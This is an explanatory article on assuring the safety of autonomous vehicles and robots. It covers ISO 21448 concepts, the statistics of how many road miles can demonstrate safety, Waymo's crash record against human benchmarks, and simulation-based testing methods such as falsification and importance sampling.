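# Safety of autonomous robots and vehicles in uncertain, changing environments: verification, runtime monitoring and fallback

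## What makes it hard to assure a machine that acts in a changing environment?

Autonomous robots and vehicles, such as driverless taxis, warehouse robots and delivery drones, sense their surroundings and choose their own movements without a person steering from moment to moment. Safety assurance means giving other people good reason to believe that such a machine will not cause unacceptable harm. Engineers have long done this for lifts, trains and aircraft, whose surroundings they could largely describe in advance, but they cannot describe a city street as fully. In *What's Really Different with AI?*, Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025) trace much of the difficulty to the fact that developers cannot foresee every situation a vehicle will meet over its lifetime.

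### From sensing to control

Most of these machines run a loop many times a second. Sensors such as cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses) record the surroundings. Perception software uses the recordings to estimate the state, meaning where the machine is, what is around it and how fast everything is moving. Prediction software extends the estimate a few seconds ahead, planning software picks a path, and a controller converts the path into steering and braking commands. The machine's movement changes what the sensors record next, and the loop starts again. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Physical AI* that a single learned model can perform several of these steps.

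Suppose a car is driving towards a chain hanging across the entrance to a car park (all figures are invented). The chain is 40 metres away, but the perception software estimates 46. Prediction is trivial because the chain doesn't move. The planner aims to stop four metres short of any obstacle, so it picks a braking profile that ends 42 metres ahead, two metres beyond the real chain. The controller follows the plan perfectly. If the error stays at six metres, the car hits the chain. If the estimate improves as the car gets closer, later passes of the loop will produce harder braking, and the car will stop in time as long as the remaining road exceeds its stopping distance.

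*Formal Verification Techniques for Vision-Based Autonomous Systems* (Mitra, Păsăreanu and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to state what perception must achieve in a case like this. The estimated distance *s*<sub>est</sub> must be within some error bound *r* of the true distance *s*, so that |*s* − *s*<sub>est</sub>| ≤ *r*. With *r* at three metres, the car in the example would plan to stop at least one metre before the chain, and engineers could analyse the rest of the loop without modelling the camera. On the road, however, the car has only the estimate, so it cannot check the bound directly.

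Delay adds a further error because the world keeps changing while the computer works. If a car is moving at 10 metres a second, a delay of 0.3 seconds puts it three metres closer to the chain than the latest image shows. Delay also makes failures hard to diagnose. Gao and colleagues give the example of a robot whose gripper closes without securing a cup. The same failure could result from an outdated position estimate, an unsuitable grasp or a movement that came too late.

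### Hazard, risk and the conditions of use

Much of the vocabulary comes from *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448), a road vehicle standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022). A hazard is a potential source of harm that arises from the vehicle's behaviour. Driving towards an obstacle without braking enough is a hazard even if nobody gets hurt. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Safety, in this tradition, means the absence of *unreasonable* risk, as judged by a society's moral concepts, so a vehicle can be safe in this sense and still injure someone.

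The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which developers specify that the system will work. It might cover the mapped streets of one city, at speeds below 60 kilometres an hour and without snow. ISO also includes the state of the machine, such as the capability of its sensors. On the industry's scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5, only Level 5 has an unlimited ODD. Robotaxis are Level 4 systems, which do all the driving, including the response to failures, but only inside their ODD. Narrowing the ODD reduces what engineers have to assure, but they still cannot list everything a vehicle might encounter inside it. Even on a dry street at noon, for example, a chain can hang across an entrance.

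Verification means showing that a system, or a model of it, meets a stated requirement. Validation means showing that the requirements and the system are adequate for the real world. NASA's systems engineering handbook expresses the difference as two questions: "Was the end product realized right?" and "Was the right end product realized?" If a car is required to stop at least two metres before any stationary vehicle, pedestrian or cyclist in its lane, and it does so in every test, verification has succeeded. The car may still drive into a chain because the requirement doesn't cover chains, an omission that only validation could have exposed.

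### Random variation, ignorance and shift

Nolte and colleagues use Burton and Herd's scheme, which sorts uncertainty by where it arises. The environment is unpredictable and only partly known. Observations are noisy and limited in field of view and resolution. The system itself is complex and has to decide on incomplete information. Uncertainty can also be divided by whether more data would reduce it, which matters for assurance too.

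Random variation (aleatory uncertainty) is the scatter in measurements taken under apparently identical conditions. For example, the estimated distance to the chain varies from one image to the next. More measurements will not reduce this variation, but they show how large it is, so engineers can leave a margin for it. Ignorance (epistemic uncertainty) is a gap in what the developers know. The team may never have recorded a chain, for instance, and so not know how the perception software responds to one. More data would fill this gap, but someone first has to notice that the data is missing. *Safe AI* (2022) uses the term "ontological" uncertainty for the gaps that such unforeseen features of the environment leave in a specification.

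Distribution shift is a change that makes the conditions met in use differ from those in the training or test data. A simple sum shows how it differs from the other two. The expected harm per kilometre is

*R* = Σ *p*(*x*) · *h*(*x*),

where *p*(*x*) is how often the car meets situation *x* in a kilometre and *h*(*x*) is the average harm when it does. Random variation sits inside *h*(*x*), since the car may detect the same chain on one pass and miss it on the next. Ignorance means that nobody knows *p*(*x*) or *h*(*x*), or that *x* is missing from the sum altogether. Distribution shift changes *p*(*x*), and sometimes adds situations that did not exist before.

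Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car misses one chain in ten. In a city where it meets a chain every 100,000 kilometres, it misses one every million kilometres. If the operator expands to a city with a chain every 2,000 kilometres, the same software misses one every 20,000 kilometres, fifty times as often. The first city's record, though accurate, is a poor guide to the second. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (Zheng, Weerakoon and colleagues, 2026) extends the warning to mathematical verification, whose guarantees also rest on assumptions that can fail when conditions shift or a sensor degrades.

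The probabilities used to estimate risk are not independent. Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024) note in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* that ISO 21448 requires developers to account for the dependence between a scenario and the condition that triggers a failure in it. If car park operators put up chains mostly at night, when cameras work worst, multiplying the average frequency of chains by the average rate of missed detections will understate the risk.

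### Harm with no broken part

An older standard, ISO 26262, deals with malfunctions, such as a failed chip, a short circuit, or a programming error that makes a component depart from its design. It assumes that the intended function is safe. ISO wrote 21448 for cases where that assumption fails, and it distinguishes two kinds of insufficiency. An insufficiency of specification is a gap or mistake in what the developers asked for, such as an incomplete rule for following distance that lets a car on cruise control drive too close to the one ahead. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor with too short a range. Either can have no effect for years until a specific feature of a scenario, called a *triggering condition*, activates it. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a motorway, even though every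 part works as built.

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, told the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, that its cars had collided with chains, gates and similar barriers (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, 2025). The regulator cited seven collisions between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo supplied information on nine more, the last in December 2024. None caused an injury. The company attributes the collisions to how its system detected the barriers or responded to them, which leaves open whether perception or planning was at fault, and the report's field for the cause is blank. The only remedy was a software update to all 1,212 vehicles. Inspecting the cars for worn or broken parts would not have revealed the defect, but without a stated cause it is impossible to say whether ISO would class it as a performance insufficiency, a gap in the specification or an ordinary software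 fault.

### The four classes of scenario

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios into four areas, numbered 1 to 4, by whether the developers know of them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour.

| Area | Class | The car and the barrier | What developers do about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Known, not hazardous | A red-and-white barrier that the car reliably detects | Confirm that it stays so |
| 2 | Known, hazardous | A thin chain that the car sometimes misses | Change the system or restrict its use until the risk is acceptable |
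| 3 | Unknown, hazardous | A kind of barrier that nobody considered and the car misses | Search for such cases, and estimate the risk from those not found |
| 4 | Unknown, not hazardous | A kind of barrier that nobody considered and the car detects anyway | Nothing specific |

Most of the difficulty is in Area 3, the unknown hazardous scenarios. Developers can evaluate known scenarios one at a time, and *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) describes this work as mainly verification. They can't write tests for scenarios that nobody has thought of, but the standard still requires them to show, with sufficient confidence, that the remaining risk from those scenarios is acceptable. Reichenbächer and colleagues infer that this requires statistical testing on a sample that represents real traffic.

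Searching does help. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes AI agents that write scenarios to test a learned control policy and then group similar failures, such as those with dense clusters of obstacles near the starting point. Each failure they find moves a scenario from area 3 to area 2, where developers can work on it. It is harder to tell how much is left in area 3. *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023) points out that ISO 21448, the standard whose title SOTIF abbreviates, lists 16 methods for evaluating residual risk but provides no metric for the size of the hazardous set. Even size would be an imperfect guide because, as Reichenbächer and colleagues stress, the areas represent numbers of scenarios and not the risk they carry, and one common unknown scenario can carry more risk than a thousand rare ones.

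*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) makes the more basic objection that the standard, though iterative, assumes developers can write a complete enough specification before deployment. ISO does require a process for monitoring vehicles in the field, and developers may have to reopen the risk evaluation when traffic rules or the environment change. These requirements partly answer the objection, but monitoring usually reveals a gap in the specification only after a vehicle has encountered it.

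### Why learned components make it harder

Conventional safety engineering starts from a complete specification, refines it into requirements for each component and checks each component against its requirements. *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) gives the example of recognising a pedestrian, for which nobody has a satisfactory specification. This is largely why developers train perception software on examples instead of programming it. A training set cannot replace a specification, because it covers only the examples in it, while a specification covers every possible input, perhaps infinitely many. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) notes that unit tests and modular design also depend on specifications, so the lack of one affects more than safety analysis.

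One difficulty is deciding how abstract a requirement should be. Zheng and colleagues note that "do not harm humans" is too ambiguous to formalise, while individual pixels carry no meaning that a requirement could use. Engineers therefore look for something in between, such as the bound on distance error above. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (2021) gives another example. It translates "identify a pedestrian" into a testable rule that the rectangle the software draws around a person may be no more than 10% larger, in any dimension, than the smallest rectangle that contains the whole person. Read literally, the rule covers only rectangles that the software draws, so a separate requirement has to cover pedestrians it misses entirely. The guidance calls the difference between what people intend and what they write down the "semantic gap".

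Even with a good requirement, nobody can check a network's behaviour case by case. A greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 shades per pixel, has 256<sup>10,000</sup> possible versions, a number about 24,000 digits long. With simpler software, engineers handle this many inputs by reading the program and finding large groups of inputs that it treats alike. This is hard to do with neural networks. Nolte and colleagues describe models with up to trillions of interacting parameters, whose output can change significantly after a slight change in the input, so a correct answer on one image is weak evidence that the network will be right about similar images. A good average score is not enough either, because a detector that finds 99% of objects may be safe or dangerous depending on which 1% it misses and how close the car is at the time.

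Researchers dispute how much of the difficulty comes from machine learning. Nolte and colleagues cite the safety researcher Koopman for the view that "Machine Learning breaks the Vee", the standard engineering process that goes from requirements down to components and back up through tests. They reply that the open environment breaks it as well. They are surely right about the chain, since a programmer writing detection rules by hand would also have had to think of chains. Machine learning adds the problems of sensitivity to small changes, opacity and dependence on a dataset.

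### What each form of assurance can answer

No single method deals with all of this, and the main ones serve different purposes. Testing, on roads or in simulation, shows how often the machine fails in the conditions that engineers tried. Mathematical proof establishes whether the machine can ever break a requirement, provided that the model of the machine and its surroundings is correct. A runtime monitor checks during operation whether a requirement or an assumption still holds, for instance whether the camera image still resembles the data used to set the error bound. An override, or safety filter, checks whether a command is safe before it reaches the brakes and steering, and changes or replaces it if not. Fallback is what the machine does when it can no longer perform its task as intended, such as pulling over and stopping. In the example of the car and the chain, testing counts missed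 chains, proof shows that the car stops if the distance error stays within three metres, the monitor detects that the error may have grown, the override brakes regardless of the planner's command, and fallback takes the car somewhere safe to wait. The industry has developed separate standards for judging whether the combined results are enough to put the car on the road.

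## How much safety can road miles demonstrate?

Developers of driverless cars often cite the distance their fleets have driven. That distance is evidence of safety only when the fleet's record is compared with the number of harmful events a less safe car would have had over the same distance. Deaths are so rare with human drivers that a driverless fleet can cover tens of millions of miles without one and still be no safer than human drivers.

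### Miles without an event

Suppose harmful events occur independently, at a constant average rate of *A* per mile. The number in *n* miles then follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of none is *e*<sup>−*An*</sup>. A car that averages one crash per million miles has a 37% chance of completing its first million without a crash, so a clean record of that length is weak evidence of safety. Its chance of completing three million miles without a crash is only 5%.

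To claim that the true rate is below *A*, engineers first choose a significance level α, which is the risk they will accept that a car with a rate of *A* or worse passes by luck. Setting *e*<sup>−*An*</sup> equal to α and solving for *n* gives

*n* = −ln(α) / *A*.

When α is 5%, −ln(α) is about 3, so the car has to cover three times the average distance between events at the rate engineers want to rule out. ISO 21448 gives this formula as an example of a stopping criterion for road tests. If an event occurs before the car has covered that distance, the car fails the test. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* explains that engineers can't then extend the test, because a bad car would get extra chances to pass and the risk of it passing by luck would rise above α. They can allow for one event if they decide to beforehand, but the required distance rises from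 3 average intervals to about 4.7. The formula is valid only if the test routes cover the situations the car will meet in service.

In the 2016 RAND Corporation report *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to American roads, where 1.09 people died per 100 million miles in 2013. A fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (2.996 / 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. That would take a hundred cars 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. The 2022 rate of 1.34 per 100 million miles, given in *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), reduces the distance only to about 224 million miles.

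More common events need far fewer miles, 3.9 million for reported injuries and 1.6 million for reported crashes. In *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply on a system safety mailing list, Bishop (2016) suggested counting crashes for this reason, since seat belts and airbags will still keep crashes from becoming deaths. The suggestion assumes that a driverless car's crashes are about as deadly as a human driver's. ISO 21448 offers a more explicit version, in which engineers divide the acceptable rate of harm by the probability that a hazardous behaviour leads to harm, which gives an acceptable rate for the behaviour. If one needless emergency stop in a hundred causes a collision, testing for needless stops takes a hundredth of the miles that testing for those collisions would. But the probability needs its own evidence and may change with the system.

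### Why a modest improvement takes billions of miles

Passing the 275-million-mile test shows only that a fleet is no worse than human drivers, and a fleet slightly safer than they are would probably fail. A fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would average 2.4 deaths over that distance, with a 9% chance of none.

Demonstrating the improvement itself requires enough deaths for the two rates to separate. For a human rate *H* and a fractional improvement *d*, Kalra and Paddock's formula can take the form

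*n* = (1 − *d*) · (*z*<sub>1</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>)² / (*d*² · *H*),

where *z*<sub>1</sub> = 1.645 sets the confidence at 95% and *z*<sub>2</sub> = 0.842 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting an improvement that is real. A 20% improvement takes about 11 billion miles. Over that distance human drivers would average 124 deaths and the better fleet 99. Chance alone typically moves the second figure by about 10 (the square root of 99), so a gap of 25 is usually visible. Over 275 million miles the averages are 3 and 2.4, which nobody could tell apart. Because *d* is squared, smaller improvements cost far more, and a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles.

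The traffic death rate used as a benchmark also changes while developers accumulate test miles. In the United States, it fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" and would need other methods, such as accelerated testing and simulation.

*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, another post on the mailing list, objects that this analysis ignores everything about a car except its miles. Developers take many precautions before a car drives anywhere, so it is more realistic to ask how much the driving adds to their existing confidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet's death rate is either equal to the human rate or a fifth of it. At the lower rate, the fleet is 11 times as likely to drive 275 million miles without a death. After those miles without a death, someone who started out 50% confident in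 the lower rate should be 92% confident, while someone who started at 10% should be at 55%. Their confidence still differs widely, and the post concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove.

### Waymo's record

The RAND calculation assumed a fleet of 100 cars, and its largest distances are those needed to demonstrate small improvements. Neither condition applies to Waymo's injury record. Waymo reports driving 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. Its crash data come from reports that a federal order requires every operator to file with NHTSA. The company calculates its human benchmark from police-reported crashes and traffic estimates in the same counties, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025) applied this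 method to the first 56.7 million miles.

By this measure, Waymo's cars had 82% fewer crashes with any injury, about 183 compared with the 1,024 or so expected of human drivers. They had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death, about three compared with 58. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault. The reduction varies a lot by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with a benchmark of 404, but 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a benchmark of 169. Rear-end crashes are harder for a car to avoid when it is the one being hit.

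The uncertainty in comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers depends almost entirely on the smaller sample, which is Waymo's. In Waymo's example of 34 crashes with an airbag deployment in 71.1 million miles, the error bars barely change whether the human benchmark rests on 100 million miles or on trillions. Waymo's sample is large enough because the difference in crash rates is so big. Jalopnik's *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers* is therefore wrong to object to such comparisons because Waymo has far fewer miles and crashes than human drivers.

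### An outside analysis

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made its own comparison for 2021 to 2024. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started with 1,692 federal crash records from all operators and kept 736 after removing duplicates, incidents during manual driving or on private property, and incidents that were not crashes. They read each narrative and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported such a crash to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of the 736, including 64 crashes of driverless Waymo cars.

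Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in that period and had 1.28 police-reportable crashes per million miles. That is 68% lower than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas (95% confidence interval: 60% to 75%). Waymo's rate of injury crashes was 81% lower. The last column of the table comes from this study, and the other columns come from Waymo's analysis.

| Area | Driverless miles to June 2026 | Injury crashes per million miles | Human benchmark | Difference | Difference in police-reportable crashes, 2021–2024 |
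|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | −76% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | −71% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | +3% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | Not covered |
| All | 271.3 million | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | −68% |

The Austin figure of +3% means very little because it rests on two crashes in roughly half a million miles. For San Francisco, the two analyses differ widely on the crash rate of human drivers. Waymo's benchmark is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, over three times its Phoenix figure. Teoh and colleagues put the rate at 1.27, slightly below their Phoenix figure. They counted only crashes in police records and covered the whole urbanised area, while Waymo adds an allowance for unreported crashes and gives more weight to the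 busiest districts. Waymo's benchmark is more than five times theirs, and the allowance accounts for a factor of only about 1.5, so most of the gap probably comes from geography and other differences in method.

A deliberately harsh comparison sets Waymo's own latest injury-crash rate, which includes any alleged injury, against the lower human rates from the IIHS study. The reduction in injury crashes then shrinks to about 47% in San Francisco and 55% overall. Waymo's rate is still lower than the human rate, but the size of the difference depends heavily on the benchmark used.

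### What the record shows about deaths

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash of a driverless car in the federal reports for 2021 to 2024. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's 50 million miles would have produced 1.1 fatal crash involvements on average, with a 33% chance of none, so the absence of deaths does not show whether Waymo's cars have a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers.

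At least one fatal crash has involved a Waymo since then. In August 2026, a car in Dallas hit a man, who then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane and died, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Human crash data include such crashes regardless of blame, so a fair comparison has to include them for Waymo too. Waymo's published analysis does not include the Dallas crash because it stops in June and does not cover that city.

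The analysis covers 271.3 million miles, close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but mileage alone doesn't meet their test, which also requires no deaths. Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says that it has too few miles to find a significant difference. Its combined category covers crashes that caused a serious injury or a death. If there were about three of these, at most about three were fatal, unless police reports are still missing for others. At the rate in the IIHS study, human drivers would have been involved in about six fatal crashes over the same distance. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have no fatal crashes 0.25% of the time, one or fewer 2% of the time, two or fewer 6% and three or fewer 15%.

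Whether the result is significant therefore depends on one or two crashes. Even three would rule out, at 95% confidence, a rate more than about 1.3 times the human rate. The count of deaths doesn't yet demonstrate a large reduction in deaths, though one is plausible given the large reduction in serious injuries.

### Which human drivers, and which of their crashes?

The human average includes people who are drunk, distracted or driving old cars. Teoh and colleagues note that it represents how people actually drive, not how well they could, and that a rate below it doesn't make a deployment "safe". Waymo replies that the average is the right benchmark for measuring its effect on current road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover. Insurers record the model year, so researchers can make a stricter comparison with newer cars. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing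 of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises claims data from 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which bodily injury claims were 92% lower than for all human-driven cars and 90% lower than for recent models with driver assistance. Old cars evidently explain little of the difference, but the newer-car benchmark still includes drunk and distracted drivers.

A more basic mistake is to compare rates that count different things. In 2022, the United States had 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. A fleet's record counts its own crashed vehicles, so comparing it with the first figure makes the fleet look much worse than it is.

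Unreported crashes by human drivers bias the comparison against driverless cars, whose operators must report far more minor incidents. Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes never reach the police and raises its benchmark accordingly. Without that correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The IIHS researchers made no such assumption and relied on their own reading of the crash narratives. That method also has a weakness, because the operators write the narratives. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to classify similar narratives. In 46% of the crashes for which the federal form named a police agency, the model classified the crash as not reportable and the narrative never mentioned the police.

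The IIHS study includes a rough check on this. Of the crashes the researchers judged not reportable, 16% had some police involvement on record. If the same share applies to the 308 driverless Waymo crashes in that group, about 49 more crashes would be added, raising the total from 64 to about 113. Waymo's rate would still be about 44% below the human rate.

Empty cars also distort comparisons of injury rates. A human-driven car always has someone in it who could be hurt, but 31 of Waymo's 64 police-reportable crashes involved a car with nobody inside. Jang found an injury in 66% of comparable human crashes, 44% of crashes with an occupied driverless car and 14% of those with an empty one. Leaving out the empty cars removes about 42% of the apparent gap in severity. Waymo's best evidence against this objection is its airbag data, since airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board. The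 data show an 82% reduction in crashes with an airbag deployment in any vehicle, the same as for injury crashes. Having fewer people at risk is also a benefit, as Teoh and colleagues acknowledge, although robotaxis could cancel it out by adding traffic.

### Roads and independence

Quartz, citing the Los Angeles Times, also reports criticism that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance, and that much of the evidence comes from Waymo or its partners.

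Both analyses exclude freeways, so neither provides evidence about safety there. In the IIHS study, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a speed limit of 25 miles an hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, though the limit was missing for about a quarter of the human drivers' crashes. Crashes on slower streets tend to be milder. Waymo's weighting by district should remove part of this difference, but no one has human mileage data detailed enough to adjust for speed limit or time of day.

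Waymo responds to the second objection that its crash reports are compulsory, its data are public and its methods have been peer reviewed. The IIHS study is more independent because outsiders judged every crash, but it still relies on mileage that Waymo publishes voluntarily. The 68% reduction would disappear only if Waymo had overstated its miles about threefold.

Jang compares the mix of crashes, which doesn't require mileage data. The share of crashes that involved no other road user was 0.19 to 0.56 times as large for driverless vehicles as for human drivers. For crashes in which one vehicle turned across another's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46. This agrees with Waymo's own figures, which show the largest reductions at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes. But a fleet could have a smaller share of these crashes and still crash more often overall, so Jang's result supports the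 pattern in Waymo's data and not the overall rate.

### New software and new cities

The Poisson model assumes a constant rate, but Waymo keeps changing its software and pools the miles from all versions. The company replies that researchers routinely pool different versions of a safety technology, that splitting the data weakens the statistics, and that recent miles dominate the total. The last point is correct, because about 50 million of the miles date from before 2025, while a comparison with the end-of-2025 total in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* shows that more than 90 million come from the first half of 2026.

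Pooling miles across software versions matters more for evidence about deaths than about serious crashes. At the early-2026 pace of about 3.5 million miles a week, about four weeks without a serious crash would be enough to show that one unchanged version's rate was below Waymo's benchmark. Showing that its fatal crash rate was below the human rate in the IIHS study would take 136 million miles, or about nine months, without a fatal crash or a software update. Evidence about deaths will therefore almost always come from a mixture of versions. A pooled average can also hide a bad update, which would affect every car that received it.

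Expanding to new cities raises the problem of distribution shift described earlier. Waymo's injury rate has been fairly stable from city to city, between 0.52 and 0.86 per million miles, while its human benchmark varies more than threefold. This is some reason to expect good performance in similar places. But Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not hold in future locations or for other companies, none of which publishes enough mileage for the same analysis. They also call their method unsustainable, because people cannot keep reading every narrative as fleets grow. In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, accepts that the cars are safer "on a limited scale" but says the present reporting system cannot support continuous monitoring of a large expansion.

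The cities in Waymo's analysis also get almost no snow, so no matter how many miles the cars drive there, the record will contain almost no information about how they handle a northern winter.

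## Can simulation find the failures that road miles miss?

A simulator lets engineers stage a blizzard, a driver running a red light or a child stepping out between parked cars as often as they like, without putting anyone at risk. But if simulated traffic is as uneventful as real traffic, they still need hundreds of millions of simulated miles to show that a car has a low death rate. Engineers therefore make the simulated conditions harder than ordinary driving. They can run a fixed library of difficult scenarios, search for situations in which the car fails, or use importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more frequent by a known factor and corrects for it afterwards. Libraries and searches can expose faults that a fleet might take years to encounter, but of the three methods, only importance sampling estimates how often the car would crash.

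### Scenario libraries

A scenario specifies the road, the weather, the other road users and what they do over time. *In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with nine practitioners at nine companies in six countries. The practitioners get their scenarios from standards and regulations, expert knowledge, recorded driving and software that generates new ones.

"A car cuts in ahead" describes many possible tests, because the gap and the speeds can vary. In *System-level simulation-based verification of Autonomous Driving Systems*, Goyal, Griggio and Tonetta generate such tests automatically. They write a simplified logical model of motorway traffic and choose which combinations of lane changes by surrounding cars the tests should cover. For each combination, their software generates the claim that it can never occur. A model checker, a program that systematically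 explores a model's possible behaviours, then searches for a counterexample, which is a sequence of events that produces the combination. The software fills in exact values, such as the time of day, and runs the result in a driving simulator. It then checks whether the car met its requirement and whether the intended situation arose, so that engineers don't credit the car with handling a situation it never met.

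Coverage here means coverage of the model, and Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on how well the model describes the surroundings. The practitioners whom Song and colleagues interviewed had no established way to tell when a scenario library was complete or realistic enough. Accident records, a common source of scenarios, also have gaps. Song, Hu and colleagues, in *Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Driving*, find that existing datasets cover common motorway and urban conflicts fairly well but under-represent rural hazards and combinations of bad conditions. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) concludes that test results are useful as evidence only if developers also validate the scenario database, the sampling method and the simulator.

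Testing a car on even a perfect library of scenarios would not give its crash rate. A car that passes 990 of 1,000 scenarios might crash every week or once in a decade, depending on how often the other ten occur on the road.

### Searching for failures

Falsification is a search for situations in which the car breaks a given requirement. It gets its name because one failure disproves the claim that the car always meets the requirement. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco, 2025) applies it to lane-keeping software. Each test is a road with a particular shape. The score is the car's greatest distance from the lane centre, and the car fails if it leaves the lane. An algorithm keeps the highest-scoring roads, combines and alters them, and tests the new ones. If the search finds no failures, the car may be safe, or the algorithm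 may not have tested the roads on which it fails.

Adaptive stress testing, which Koren and colleagues applied to autonomous vehicles in 2018, uses reinforcement learning to search for failures. An agent controls the car's surroundings, such as the movements of pedestrians, and receives a reward when the car fails. It also receives a penalty for improbable behaviour, which directs the search towards failures that could plausibly happen.

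Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, ran a related search in which the agent controlled the eight vehicles nearest the test car. Every tenth of a second, each vehicle could change lanes or choose one of 31 accelerations. Ordinary reinforcement learning made no progress, because almost all of its training data came from safe moments. The researchers then discarded the 99.3% of time steps when no crash was near, and the agent learned to cause crashes. In one of them, three vehicles surrounded the car so it could not escape. Real drivers are unlikely to do that, so such a crash may have little bearing on safety. *Adversarial Safety-Critical Scenario Generation using Naturalistic Human Driving Priors* (2024) therefore rewards natural driving as well as crashes, and generally gives natural driving more weight.

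Searches can also be slow because every candidate test needs its own simulation. For drones, *Symmetry-Aware Surrogate-Assisted Testing of UAVs* (2026) uses a fast learned model to predict how close a drone will come to an obstacle, then runs only the tests likely to be critical in the full simulator.

The clearest evidence that a search can find what ordinary operation misses also comes from drones. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) describes a tool that tests software for search-and-rescue drones by varying the timing of commands and the flying conditions. It found eight faults, including one in which a drone ignored a command to land. It also raised three false alarms because its pass-or-fail rules were incomplete. The developers had found only one of the eight faults in the 18 months of work that followed the tested version, which included thousands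 of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights.

### Making danger common without distorting the crash rate

Importance sampling is easiest to explain with invented numbers. Suppose another driver runs a red light in front of the car on one trip in 100,000, and the car crashes in one in ten of those cases and never otherwise. It then crashes once per million trips on average, so ordinary simulation would need an average of 50 million trips to produce 50 crashes.

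If engineers make someone run a red light on every second trip, the car meets about 500 red-light runners in 1,000 trips and crashes about 50 times. Since red-light runners are now 50,000 times too common, each crash counts as 1/50,000, or 0.00002, of a crash. The estimated crash rate is 50 × 0.00002 / 1,000, which is again one per million trips, with 50,000 times less driving.

In general, engineers draw *n* trips from the altered traffic and calculate

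*P*(crash) ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *W*(*x*<sub>i</sub>) · *I*(*x*<sub>i</sub>), with *W*(*x*) = *p*(*x*) / *q*(*x*).

Here *I*(*x*) is 1 if trip *x* ends in a crash and 0 if it doesn't, *p*(*x*) is the probability of the trip in ordinary traffic, and *q*(*x*) is its probability in the altered traffic. The estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average over many repetitions of the test, as long as *q*(*x*) is above zero for every trip that could occur in ordinary traffic and end in a crash.

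A single run of the test can still give a misleading estimate. Suppose the car has an unsuspected fault that causes one crash per million trips without a red-light runner, raising its true crash rate to two per million. Only about 500 of the 1,000 test trips could reveal the fault, and there is about a 0.05% chance that any of them will. If one does, that crash counts as two, and the estimate jumps to about one crash per 500 trips. Otherwise the estimate stays near one per million, half the true rate. The estimate is correct on average over all repetitions, but a single run almost always gives one that is too low.

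In a 2023 *Nature* paper, Feng and colleagues applied this method to full traffic. A simulated trip includes thousands of decisions by other drivers, and its weight *W* is the product of the ratios for all of them. Altering every decision would make *W* vary too much to give a useful estimate. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to choose when one nearby vehicle should make a dangerous manoeuvre, and with what probability, while the rest of the traffic drove normally. On a two-lane motorway, the simulated car crashed in 0.32% of 400-metre drives, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting, the crash rate and the mix of crash types agreed with those from ordinary simulation. Estimating the rate to within 30% took 190 million drives (76 million kilometres) in ordinary simulation and 91,000 drives (about 36,000 kilometres) with the new method.

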